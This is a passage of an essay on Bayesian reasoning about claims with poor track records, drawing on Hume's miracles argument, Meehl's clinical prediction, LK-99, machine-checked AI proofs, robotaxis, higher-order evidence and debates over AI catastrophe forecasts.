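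People with a poor record often say that it dates from a time when methods were worse. Pessimists about science answer that earlier theories were also better than their predecessors, and scientists discarded them anyway. Park (2019), in *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*, rejects both this answer and the original induction. The answer does show, however, that improving on earlier theories is not enough to set the present theory apart.

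A specific improvement is better evidence if it removes the cause of the earlier failures. People kept believing in spontaneous generation partly because microbes from the air got into their broth. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur boiled broth in flasks with long curved necks that trapped dust and the microbes it carried, and nothing grew. He could explain what had gone wrong in the earlier experiments and how his prevented it. But better equipment doesn't solve Stanford's problem, because it doesn't supply the theory nobody has thought of.

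The most convincing evidence that methods have improved is a new track record. Nobody holds the failures of ancient Greek weather forecasters against modern ones, because people have checked modern forecasts many thousands of times. Even a short track record can be enough. Suppose claims of some kind used to come true one time in 14, and three of the first four made with a new method come true. At the old rate, this would happen in about one of every 740 sets of four claims. If the new success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the same result would happen one time in five. The likelihood ratio in favour of a real change is about 150, so someone who initially gave the change a 5 percent chance should now give it 89 percent.

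Judging whether scientists' methods have improved by whether their theories last can take decades. Physicists accepted the optical ether for about eighty years, from Fresnel's work to Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. A theory they have accepted since 1980 has not yet lasted that long, so its survival alone doesn't show that their methods have improved.

Norton, following the philosopher Stathis Psillos, thinks the pessimistic induction's worst fault is that it ignores the evidence we already have for a present theory. An astronomer should not doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun just because Ptolemy thought otherwise. That is right, but some kinds of evidence also supported the failed theories. Ptolemy's followers could predict where the planets would appear in the sky, so such predictions do little to distinguish modern astronomy from theirs. Successfully sending a spacecraft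 to a planet does much more to distinguish the two.

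## What evidence about the case can outweigh a bad record

A spacecraft that reaches its target is strong evidence for modern astronomy because Ptolemy's followers never had a success of that kind. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume argued that some records are too uniform for ordinary evidence to overcome. His example was a witness who reports a miracle, such as a dead man coming back to life. In everyone's experience the dead stay dead, but people often lie or make mistakes. Hume therefore compared how likely it was that the witness was lying or mistaken with how likely it was that the miracle had happened. He would believe the report only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event.

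### The lottery and the urn

Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, replied that people rightly break Hume's rule whenever they read a newspaper. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and prints the winning number of a lottery with 10,000 tickets. That number had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning, and the newspaper has a 1 in 3 chance of being wrong, so under Hume's rule we should reject the report. The same would be true of any number the newspaper printed, so we could never believe a lottery result. Price concluded that if an honest witness is right nine times in ten, an event the witness reports has a 90 percent chance of having happened, however improbable it was beforehand.

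In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher John Earman uses Bayes' theorem to show that Price was right about lotteries but wrong in general. If this witness reports that ticket 79 won a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the report is 90 percent likely to be true. But if the witness sees someone draw a ball from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, and reports that it was white, the chance that the report is true is only 1 in 112, although drawing the white ball was as improbable as ticket 79 winning.

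The two reports differ in how likely they were to be made by mistake. If ticket 79 lost, the witness could have named any of hundreds of other wrong numbers, and would name 79 only about once in 10,000 draws. The report that 79 won therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, which is enough to turn odds of 1 to 999 into 9 to 1. If the ball was black, the witness could only be wrong by calling it white, which would happen one time in ten, so the report of a white ball has a likelihood ratio of only 9.

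A lottery report becomes as weak as the urn report if the witness has bet on ticket 79 and would name that number in any false report. Price saw this danger when he said we would hardly believe a man who claimed to have heard his own age, the day of the month and the year drawn together, because he might have made it up to impress us.

Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, repairs Hume's rule. Under the repaired rule, testimony can make an improbable event likely only if a false report of that particular event would be even less probable than the event itself. No one can use this rule to dismiss a whole class of reports in advance, because applying it requires asking how a false report might have arisen in each case.

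Whether evidence can outweigh a claim's bad record depends on how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. A confident announcement of a breakthrough is weak evidence, since people who are mistaken about a breakthrough announce it just as confidently. A detailed result that mistaken people could hardly have produced is stronger evidence.

Weak evidence can add up if it is independent. If four witnesses who each err one time in ten separately report a white ball, there is an 87 percent chance that the ball was white. But this works only if the claim still has some chance of being true given the record. Hume sometimes wrote as if uniform experience left no chance. Earman points out that physicists have never seen a proton decay, yet they pay for experiments to look for it, which would make no sense if the record had reduced the chance to zero.

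A witness's credibility also depends on what other stories they tell. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses a man called Henry who tells one improbable story after another. Each story is evidence for only the event it reports, but every one is also evidence that Henry is a liar. Someone who reports a single improbable event does not lose credibility in this way.

### The broken leg

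The psychologist Paul Meehl spent much of his career comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In the 1950s he described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. A formula based on facts such as age and profession gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula ignores broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in its data. But we know from plenty of other experience that people who can't walk seldom go out, so this reason for overruling the formula has a better record than the formula.

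Experts see such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review in *Science* that clinicians left to their own judgment "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries). In one study they described, a formula for detecting progressive brain damage was right in 83 percent of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58 percent, and in 75 percent when they were told the formula's answer, so they would have done better to copy it. Meehl wrote in the 1996 preface to his book on the subject, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that clinicians were more accurate than formulas in at most 5 percent of 136 studies.

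Unnecessary exceptions can make a good formula's forecasts much less accurate. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 100 professors will go to the cinema, and 90 of them do. Two of the ten who stay at home have broken legs. A forecaster who makes exceptions only for those two gets 92 right. A forecaster who also makes exceptions for 18 others, for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant, gets about 77 right. With a formula this accurate, a reason for an exception improves the forecast only if its likelihood ratio is above 9, meaning it is more than nine times as likely to be present when a professor stays at home as when a professor goes. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a feeling that the professor seemed tired doesn't.

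### Why the earlier claims failed

The broken leg matters because the formula's data came from people who could walk. This suggests that we can judge whether a bad record applies to a new case by finding out why the earlier claims failed and checking whether the same cause is present.

As before, a record of 2 successes in 40 gives the next claim a chance of about 7 percent under the rule of succession. Suppose 30 of the 38 failures came from contaminated samples, and tests show that the new sample is clean. Those 30 failures then have little bearing on the new claim, so the relevant record is 2 successes in 10, and the chance rises to 25 percent. The record still counts against the claim because the other eight failures had different causes. If the tests leave an even chance that the new sample is contaminated, the claim's chance drops from 25 percent to 12.5 percent.

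If contamination had caused all 38 failures, those failures would be no reason to doubt a claim based on a clean sample. The claim's supporters would still need positive evidence for it.

The record also becomes irrelevant once people can observe the outcome. For example, once a bridge has opened, people don't need statistics on how often bridges open late to judge whether this one opened on time. Some facts only weaken the record, either because they remove some causes of failure and leave others, or because nobody is sure that they remove any. If nobody knows why the earlier claims failed, nobody can show that the reason has gone, so the record keeps most of its force.

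### LK-99

In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. All known ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure, so a material that needed neither would be very valuable. So many earlier claims to have found such a material had failed that physicists joked about "unidentified superconducting objects".

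Those claims usually failed because impure samples or incomplete measurements made an ordinary material look like a superconductor. The LK-99 claim had both problems from the start. The team's samples were mixtures. Its video showed a flake tilting above a magnet with one edge still touching it, which ordinary magnetic materials can also do. The electrical resistance dropped sharply at about 104 °C, but the recipe leaves behind copper sulphide, which changes structure and abruptly loses resistance near that temperature. Researchers in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that the material is an insulator.

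Traders on prediction markets, where a contract's price can be read as a probability, became much more hopeful at the start of August, when a Chinese laboratory posted a video of its own levitating flake. Prices collapsed within about two weeks as other laboratories failed to reproduce the effect. A trader who began at 2 percent and then paid 25 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if the claim was true was treating the new evidence as having a likelihood ratio of about 16. A half-levitating flake was not evidence that strong, because impure samples without any superconductivity can easily half-levitate too.

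In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported that a ceramic became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any material then known, though still far below freezing. Laboratories in Tokyo and Houston had reproduced the result by the end of the year. Independent replication with a complete set of measurements would have distinguished this real discovery from the false ones, and LK-99 never had it.

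### Proofs that a computer can check

Claimed proofs of famous open problems also have a terrible record. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of claimed solutions to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The list reached 116 entries. About half claimed to prove that the answer is yes, and most of the others that it is no. Experts accepted none of them, and the question is still open.

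Long proofs often fail because one step among thousands is wrong and no reader notices. A proof assistant removes that cause of failure by checking that every step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the ones before. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Thomas Hales wanted to use machine checking to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, while Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself that one of his proofs was right. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reported that mathematicians had verified Scholze's theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

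In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, but she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why they applied.

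In an ordinary submission, those faults would be good reasons to stop reading, because papers by cranks often have them. Here they hardly matter, because bad writing does not make a wrong proof more likely to pass the checker. Suppose only one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct and all the correct ones can pass. If a wrong one has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, a proof that passes is about 1,000 times more likely to be right than wrong. This easily meets Millican's version of Hume's rule, because a false certificate is much rarer than a true proof.

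The checker certifies only the formal statement it receives, so someone has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results. But comparing two statements is much less work than checking a proof. One of the other results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page proof and a nine-line formal statement. In November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the same function, in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A computer can check a proof of that length, though no referee could read it.

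OpenAI's release covered 372 problems, and only 42 percent of the results had complete Lean certificates. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that some of the others "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three papers because of sign errors the day after the release and patched 14, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Leech and colleagues say that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But proof assistants catch sign errors, so the record of past claimed proofs remains a reason to be careful with results that lack a certificate.

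### Driverless cars

In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions missed their deadlines, as did many others, so by 2020 it was reasonable to discount any new date.

Self-driving cars had long been able to handle most driving. The delay came from rare situations in which a human driver had to take over, such as a confusing roadworks layout or a person behaving oddly in the street. Demonstrations with a driver ready at the wheel were therefore weak evidence of how close the companies were to a driverless service. Carrying members of the public with nobody in the driver's seat was stronger evidence.

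Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened such a service in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline. It was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, and more than 400,000 in six American metropolitan areas by February 2026. The missed dates are no longer a good reason to think driverless taxis don't work, because the taxis are already carrying passengers.

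Those dates are still useful for judging promises about other places. Waymo chose areas that it had mapped in detail, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. It overcame the cause of failure in those areas, but not on every road in every kind of weather. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla's service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, but it came nowhere near that.

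### Excuses made to order

A difference between cases matters only if it affects the outcome. Price advised people who argue from experience to make sure that the past and present cases are "perfectly alike". Earman's discussion of Hume shows why that standard is too strict. No two cases are alike in every respect, so anyone who dislikes a record can always find some difference.

Past cases can show whether a difference between the new claim and the failed ones matters. A new team's generous funding is no reason to expect success if earlier well-funded teams failed as often as the rest. The team's supporters should also have named the difference before looking at which claims succeeded. Suppose a record contains two successes, and the new claim has ten irrelevant features that each turn up in half of all claims. There is a 94 percent chance that both successes share at least one of those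 features. This is why a feature found by searching the record needs to be tested on a fresh set of cases, and why so few of the features of crashed booms survived a strict statistical test.

A new kind of evidence may have no track record. Before anyone had machine-checked a major proof, for example, nobody could count how often the method worked. The supporter then has to explain how the difference from past cases removes the old cause of failure, and say in advance what result would show that it hasn't. When Waymo ran cars with nobody in the driver's seat, the public could see whether the cars still needed drivers. The claim "our software is much better this year" offered no such test, and companies could have made it before every missed date.

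Hume wrote that an Indian prince who had never seen ice "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe in it. This was awkward for Hume because the reports of ice were true. To make an exception for this case, he added a note to a later edition explaining that the prince had experience only of a hot climate and could not tell from it what water does in the cold. Earman regards the note as a muddle. Millican points out that a Christian could answer Hume in much the same way, by agreeing that the dead normally stay dead but saying that God made an exception for Jesus.

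Hume was late to consider climate, but the prince could have tested whether it mattered using things he already knew. Steam turns to water as it cools, and molten metal turns solid. Those cases would not have proved that water freezes, but they would have given him a reason to take the reports seriously. Divine intervention may explain the disputed resurrection, but it does not distinguish between any earlier cases whose outcomes both sides accept.

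## How far to trust one's own sense that an argument is sound

The prince had to decide for himself whether steam and molten metal were a good guide to water. Anyone who weighs evidence against a bad record also relies on their own judgment, which has an error rate, just as a witness's testimony does.

Suppose a reader finds arguments sound in 80 percent of cases where the conclusion is true and in 10 percent of cases where it is false. Finding a new argument sound then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which turns prior odds of 1 to 13 that the conclusion is true into 8 to 13, a probability of about 38 percent. The conclusion is still probably false, even though the reader can't find anything wrong with the argument.

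A stronger feeling of conviction doesn't necessarily help. If the reader finds the argument overwhelming in 40 percent of the true cases and 5 percent of the false ones, the ratio is still 8. A reader who is fooled in one false case out of ten can't get a ratio above 10 just from finding no flaw, because the argument can seem sound in at most 100 percent of the true cases. The table assumes prior odds of 1 to 13 and a reader who still recognises 80 percent of the true cases.

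| False cases in which the argument seems sound | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 86% |
| 5% | 16 | 55% |
| 10% | 8 | 38% |
| 20% | 4 | 24% |
| 80% | 1 | 7% |

Hardly anyone knows which row they belong in. A reader could find out by judging a mixture of good arguments and refuted ones without knowing which are which. Even if the reader saw through all 20 refuted arguments in such a test, the rule of succession would still give a 1 in 22 chance of falling for the next one, so the ratio could not exceed 22.

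Checking the argument again helps less than people expect. Two independent checks with a likelihood ratio of 8 each would raise the chance that the argument is sound to 83 percent, but a reader who has missed a mistake once will often miss it again for the same reason, so a colleague with different training is a better second check.

### A proof that 1 equals 2

A well-known false proof shows how little it can mean to find no flaw:

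1. Let a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Let a and b both be 1: 2 = 1.

The mistake is in step 5, which divides by a − b, which is zero. Pupils who can't find the mistake are still right to reject the conclusion. The prior odds that 1 equals 2 are so small that a likelihood ratio of 8 makes no practical difference, so these pupils should conclude that they have missed something.

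In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can know an argument is misleading even if they have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't say where it goes wrong. If they know the conclusion is false, they can infer there is a flaw somewhere.

People can reject a proof that 1 equals 2 because they know the conclusion is false. Someone whose only reason for doubt is a record of 2 successes in 40 can't do the same, because nobody knows that a claim is false when it has a 7 percent chance of being true. Dogmatic people can also say "I know that's false" about anything they dislike. A physicist can say it about a perpetual motion machine because the laws of thermodynamics have independent evidence behind them.

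### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. Reading other cranks finally got Alexander out of this cycle. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike, and every theory seemed practically proven.

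Alexander had learned something about his own error rate without learning any ancient history. If four incompatible theories all seem proven, at least three of them have fooled the reader. He decided to believe the professors of archaeology, even when a clever argument against them made sense to him. He called this policy *epistemic learned helplessness*. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", and "learned helplessness" is the psychologists' term for when animals stop trying to escape after repeated failures.

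Alexander defends the policy in Bayesian terms. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. That is correct, but he adds that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right. This doesn't follow, because a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged rather than reducing them to zero.

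Alexander follows the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should apply it more widely, since otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything. Responsible doctors similarly ignore exciting new studies until reviews of many studies confirm them.

The drawback of Alexander's policy is that it also rejects arguments for surprising claims that are true. Suppose 100 of 1,400 surprising claims are true. If the reader with a ratio of 8 accepted every claim whose argument seemed sound, they would accept 80 true claims and 130 false ones. Under Alexander's policy, they would accept none. Accepting the claims is better only if accepting a true one does more than about 1.6 times as much good as accepting a false one does harm. A reader whom true and false arguments convince equally often would accept 80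 true claims and 1,040 false ones, so the good from a true claim would have to be more than 13 times the harm from a false one.

Pupils who refuse to believe any strange result in algebra will rightly reject the trick proof that 1 equals 2, but they will also reject some true results. For example, let x be 0.999…, with the nines going on for ever. Then 10x is 9.999…, and subtracting x from this leaves 9x = 9, so x = 1. Many pupils suspect a similar trick here, but the result is true.

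Alexander accepts this drawback. He says only people without this kind of helplessness can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. He also points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up among believers, so the policy can preserve old errors as well as old truths. Some of the loss is avoidable, because a person who declines to act on an argument can still pass it on to someone better able to check it.

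### When the doubted reasoning is correct

Philosophers disagree about whether higher-order evidence should change a belief that somebody has reasoned out correctly. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that it should. His main example is a volunteer in an experiment on a drug that leaves people feeling normal but makes 80 percent of them get logic puzzles wrong nearly every time. The volunteer drinks a coffee and tries a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? The volunteer correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, then learns from the experimenters that the coffee contained the drug.

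The facts of the puzzle still guarantee the answer. But Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident in it, and asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on it. If the answer were a dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to prescribe it without asking someone else to check it.

If the volunteer replies, "My answer is right, so I must be one of the lucky 20 percent," people whom the drug has affected could say the same, because they feel just as sure. Christensen concludes that the volunteer has to "bracket", or set aside, reasons that are in fact conclusive. A friend who knows the same facts but hasn't drunk the coffee can still rely on those reasons.

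Suppose 100 people drink the coffee, and the 20 who are immune answer correctly while the other 80 don't. If all of them remain certain, their average Brier score is 0.80. If they all lower their confidence to 20 percent, it is 0.16, which is much better. The 20 who were right do worse by lowering their confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports a general complaint of this kind, that such evidence predictably leads perfect reasoners away from the truth. But people who have drunk the coffee can't tell whether they are among the 20.

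Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that a belief can stay rational despite strong evidence that it is not. Someone who follows the rule "lower your confidence when you have evidence that your reasoning went wrong" could also have evidence that they are misapplying the rule, or that the rule itself is mistaken. A higher rule could deal with that case, but the same doubts could arise about that rule too. So either the rules go on for ever or one of them is immune to doubt. If one rule can be immune, it is unclear why the ordinary rules of logic can't be.

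But Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't recommend ignoring the warning. In one example, a climber carefully checks an anchor and rope, then learns that thin air may be impairing their reasoning. If the checks were correct, the belief that the rope is safe may remain rational, but a climber who disregards the warning can still be criticized, because habitually disregarding such warnings is a bad way to find the truth. So the two philosophers disagree more about what makes a belief rational than about what the climber should do. For someone deciding how much to stake on an argument, Christensen's approach is more useful, since people can follow it without already knowing whether they reasoned correctly.

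Some philosophers, called level-splitters, say that people in this position should keep the original belief while doubting that their evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection by Sophie Horowitz. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel, then learns that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. If she stays confident in ten such calculations, as level-splitters advise, she can count them as ten successes. Pilots who are right half the time would get ten out of ten only about 1 time in 1,000, so she could conclude that the altitude doesn't affect her. But this track record is worthless, because she scored her answers using the reasoning that is in doubt.

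Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments depends on an assumption that nobody can justify. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen suggested that people could keep their confidence but become more willing to change it when new evidence arrives. In *Conditionalization, Doxastic Resilience, and Higher-Order Defeat*, Forster (2026) sees a serious problem with adding such a requirement if Bayesian rules already govern how people respond to new evidence.

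Suppose a mathematician spots the division by zero in the proof that 1 equals 2, then learns that she has taken the drug in Christensen's example, which impairs reasoning. On Christensen's view, she should become less sure that the mistake is in step 5 but stay sure that 1 is not 2, because she knew that long before she took the drug. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, her belief about step 5 can remain rational, though it would be unreasonable of her to dismiss the warning about the drug. On either view, a pupil who has taken the drug and finds every step convincing should reject the conclusion.

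### Long chains and the people who find them convincing

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised similar doubts about arguments that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Sempere put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 percent and distrusted estimates as high as 80 percent by 2070.

He thought part of the problem was long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. He compared them to the argument that a tax on land value can't distort economic decisions because the amount of land is fixed. The argument seems sound, but somebody has to assess what the land is worth, and that could introduce distortions. Many of the AI arguments he knew also dated from before deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and he was unsure which still applied.

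People also disagree about the structure of the argument. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, its probability is 33 percent. If any one of five independent failures is enough, and each has a 20 percent chance, the probability is 67 percent. Sempere leaned towards the first view. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, argued that breaking the risk into steps biases the estimate downwards. Sempere felt social pressure to accept this argument, but would have preferred to give both views some weight.

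His other main worry was selection. A small, clever community had spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no comparable group had worked on the other side. A fellow forecaster compared this with Christian apologetics, where believers write most of the arguments because people who find the subject absurd do something else.

Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument, and those it convinces go to work in the field. If they have the same error rates as the reader above, about 800 would join if the conclusion were true and 100 if it were false. Either way, everyone in the field would find the argument convincing, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The number of people who heard the argument and didn't join would be much better evidence, but nobody records it.

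A member of MIRI's communications staff replied to Sempere that selection was a real but minor factor. People had been arguing about AI risk for decades, and unequal effort in searching for arguments matters less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth. Machine-learning researchers outnumbered people worried about AI risk and had reasons to play down the danger. MIRI had begun by trying to speed up AI, and it lost an early donor, Peter Thiel, when it became pessimistic.

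The reply also warned that if people treat a long list of arguments for danger as one-sided, and a balanced list as a sign that its writers aren't really worried, no list could persuade them. Sempere answered that he could still learn from experiments, mathematical proofs and his own use of AI models, and that only weak or vague arguments would move him much less. That seems the right response to selection, because having one side do most of the writing makes a count of arguments poor evidence but doesn't weaken a result that anyone can check.

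### One chain of reasoning or many perspectives

Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways of making decisions with uncertain arguments. *Sequence thinking* means putting the best estimate of every factor into a single model and accepting the result. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the question from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain, however extreme their conclusions.

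He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccine charity twice, and cuts the estimate for the space charity successively by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent, for reasons such as uncertainty, expert opinion and the better track record of charities like the vaccine one. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. A cluster thinker counts the huge estimate as one point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because the more reliable considerations favour it.

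A single bad estimate can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson gave ten conditions under which it makes sense to pay for cryonics, the freezing of one's body after death in the hope of revival. He thought each had a 50 to 80 percent chance of being met, which puts the chance of meeting all ten between 0.1 and 11 percent. But if the true chance for one of them is 1 in 100,000, the chance of meeting all ten can't be higher than that.

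Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who has an argument for jumping from a height. They could adjust the argument to allow for being drunk, but they would have to choose the size of the adjustment while drunk. It is safer to set a fixed limit on how far any uncertain argument can justify unusual behaviour. A person with such a limit can say "I see no problem with your reasoning" and still give the argument little weight.

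Karnofsky doesn't want people to give up sequence thinking. It makes assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them, and it produces ideas that conventional opinion would suppress. He was too slow to accept several such ideas, including the case for giving aid to poor countries rather than at home, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice. Someone who wants to persuade a cluster thinker should therefore make the argument less uncertain or find a different kind of argument for the same conclusion.

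The perspectives used in cluster thinking may not be independent. Expert opinion and a feeling that an idea is strange may agree with the record of similar ideas because both are based on that record. Someone who treats all three as separate points against the idea then counts the record three times.

### Discounting twice

People can similarly count the same evidence twice when they allow for both a poor record and their own fallibility. Multiplying odds of 1 to 13, or 7 percent, by 8 because an argument seems sound is right only if the record includes all claims of the kind, whether or not their arguments seemed sound. If it includes only claims whose arguments seemed sound to this reader, the 7 percent already allows for the reader's approval, just as it allowed for the experts' confidence when every claim counted had experts behind it. It also allows for the times the reader was fooled,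 so being easily fooled is no reason to lower the figure further.

A new cause of error justifies a further discount. Christensen describes a hospital doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. If his record comes from ordinary shifts, it doesn't reflect the effects of exhaustion, so he should lower his confidence further.

People could easily discount an estimate twice for the same worries, as one reply to Sempere shows. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 5 percent. The staff member had found the arguments for a high risk fairly persuasive and arrived at a higher figure, then lowered it because of worries like Sempere's. Suppose the higher figure was 30 percent. Going from 30 to 5 percent divides the odds by about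 8. Dividing the odds by 8 again after reading Sempere's essay would lower the estimate to 0.6 percent, even though the 5 percent already accounted for the essay's main worries.

Another commenter suspected that many people say 5 percent only because they can't rule the danger out, and asked why they didn't say 1 in 1,000. If so, their figure may not include any discount. People can avoid both problems by writing down their estimate before and after each adjustment, and the reason for it.

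## Warnings of AI catastrophe and the record of false alarms

Many people who put the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 or less do so because prophets have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times. For warnings of extinction, this record is weaker evidence than it seems, because no one would have survived to record a correct one. But most of the warnings that sceptics cite were about the collapse of civilisation, which would leave survivors to record it, so the sceptics' argument needs a fuller answer.

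### A century of predicted apocalypses

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor compares the fear of AI to earlier fears of technological catastrophe and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". After the First World War, he writes, nearly every Western thinker began to worry that modern weapons would destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking the sun) or a planet too hot to live on. Now many people fear AI.

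In Landau-Taylor's account, these fears follow a common course. Intellectuals point out that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, which is usually true. Some of them then describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions, which the careful ones state openly. Journalists and activists repeat the story without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern starting with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025. *AI 2027* had to add a note saying that 2027 was only its writers' most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

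If all seven of the earlier predictions failed, the rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 9 chance of coming true, which is still high for a catastrophe. But few of the seven were clear false alarms. Landau-Taylor himself says that rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers because governments required it, so people at least partly heeded the warning about pollution. The warnings about fallout and nuclear winter concerned the effects of a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. He also cites smoke from oil fires in 1991 and wildfires in 2017 that did not behave as the nuclear-winter models predicted, which is better evidence against those models. Baldwin correctly predicted that bombers would destroy cities, though he was wrong about civilisation, and the worst effects of global warming are not due yet.

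That leaves the warnings about overpopulation and exhausted resources, which are closely related, as the clearest failures. Two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about warnings of AI catastrophe.

Landau-Taylor might accept much of this, since he says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. He mainly objects to the leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". That objection is reasonable, but he offers little evidence for his own view that the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilisation. The speed of AI progress is also the part of the argument that researchers can measure best, and in recent years forecasters have underestimated it more often than not.

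*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly objects that the *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI able to improve AI would set off faster and faster progress, has gone sixty years without empirical validation. For most of those years no machine could do any useful research on AI, so the theory did not predict an explosion. The absence of one counts against the theory only after machines can do that research.

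### Crying wolf

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The moderator, journalist Kevin Roose, said that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended.

Guo's history is doubtful. Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that electric cables go underground after overhead wires killed several people. But these were fears of local harm, and the fear of overhead wires was justified. Landau-Taylor, who shares Guo's scepticism, found no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War. The closest was a worry among Victorian intellectuals that coal would run out.

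Whether Roose was right depends on what the advocates had predicted. Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first declined to release in full. Newspapers reported that it was "too dangerous" to publish. OpenAI said it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding little sign of misuse. One could fairly call this a false alarm about misuse, though it delayed the full release by only nine months and OpenAI never predicted that GPT-2 would cause a catastrophe.

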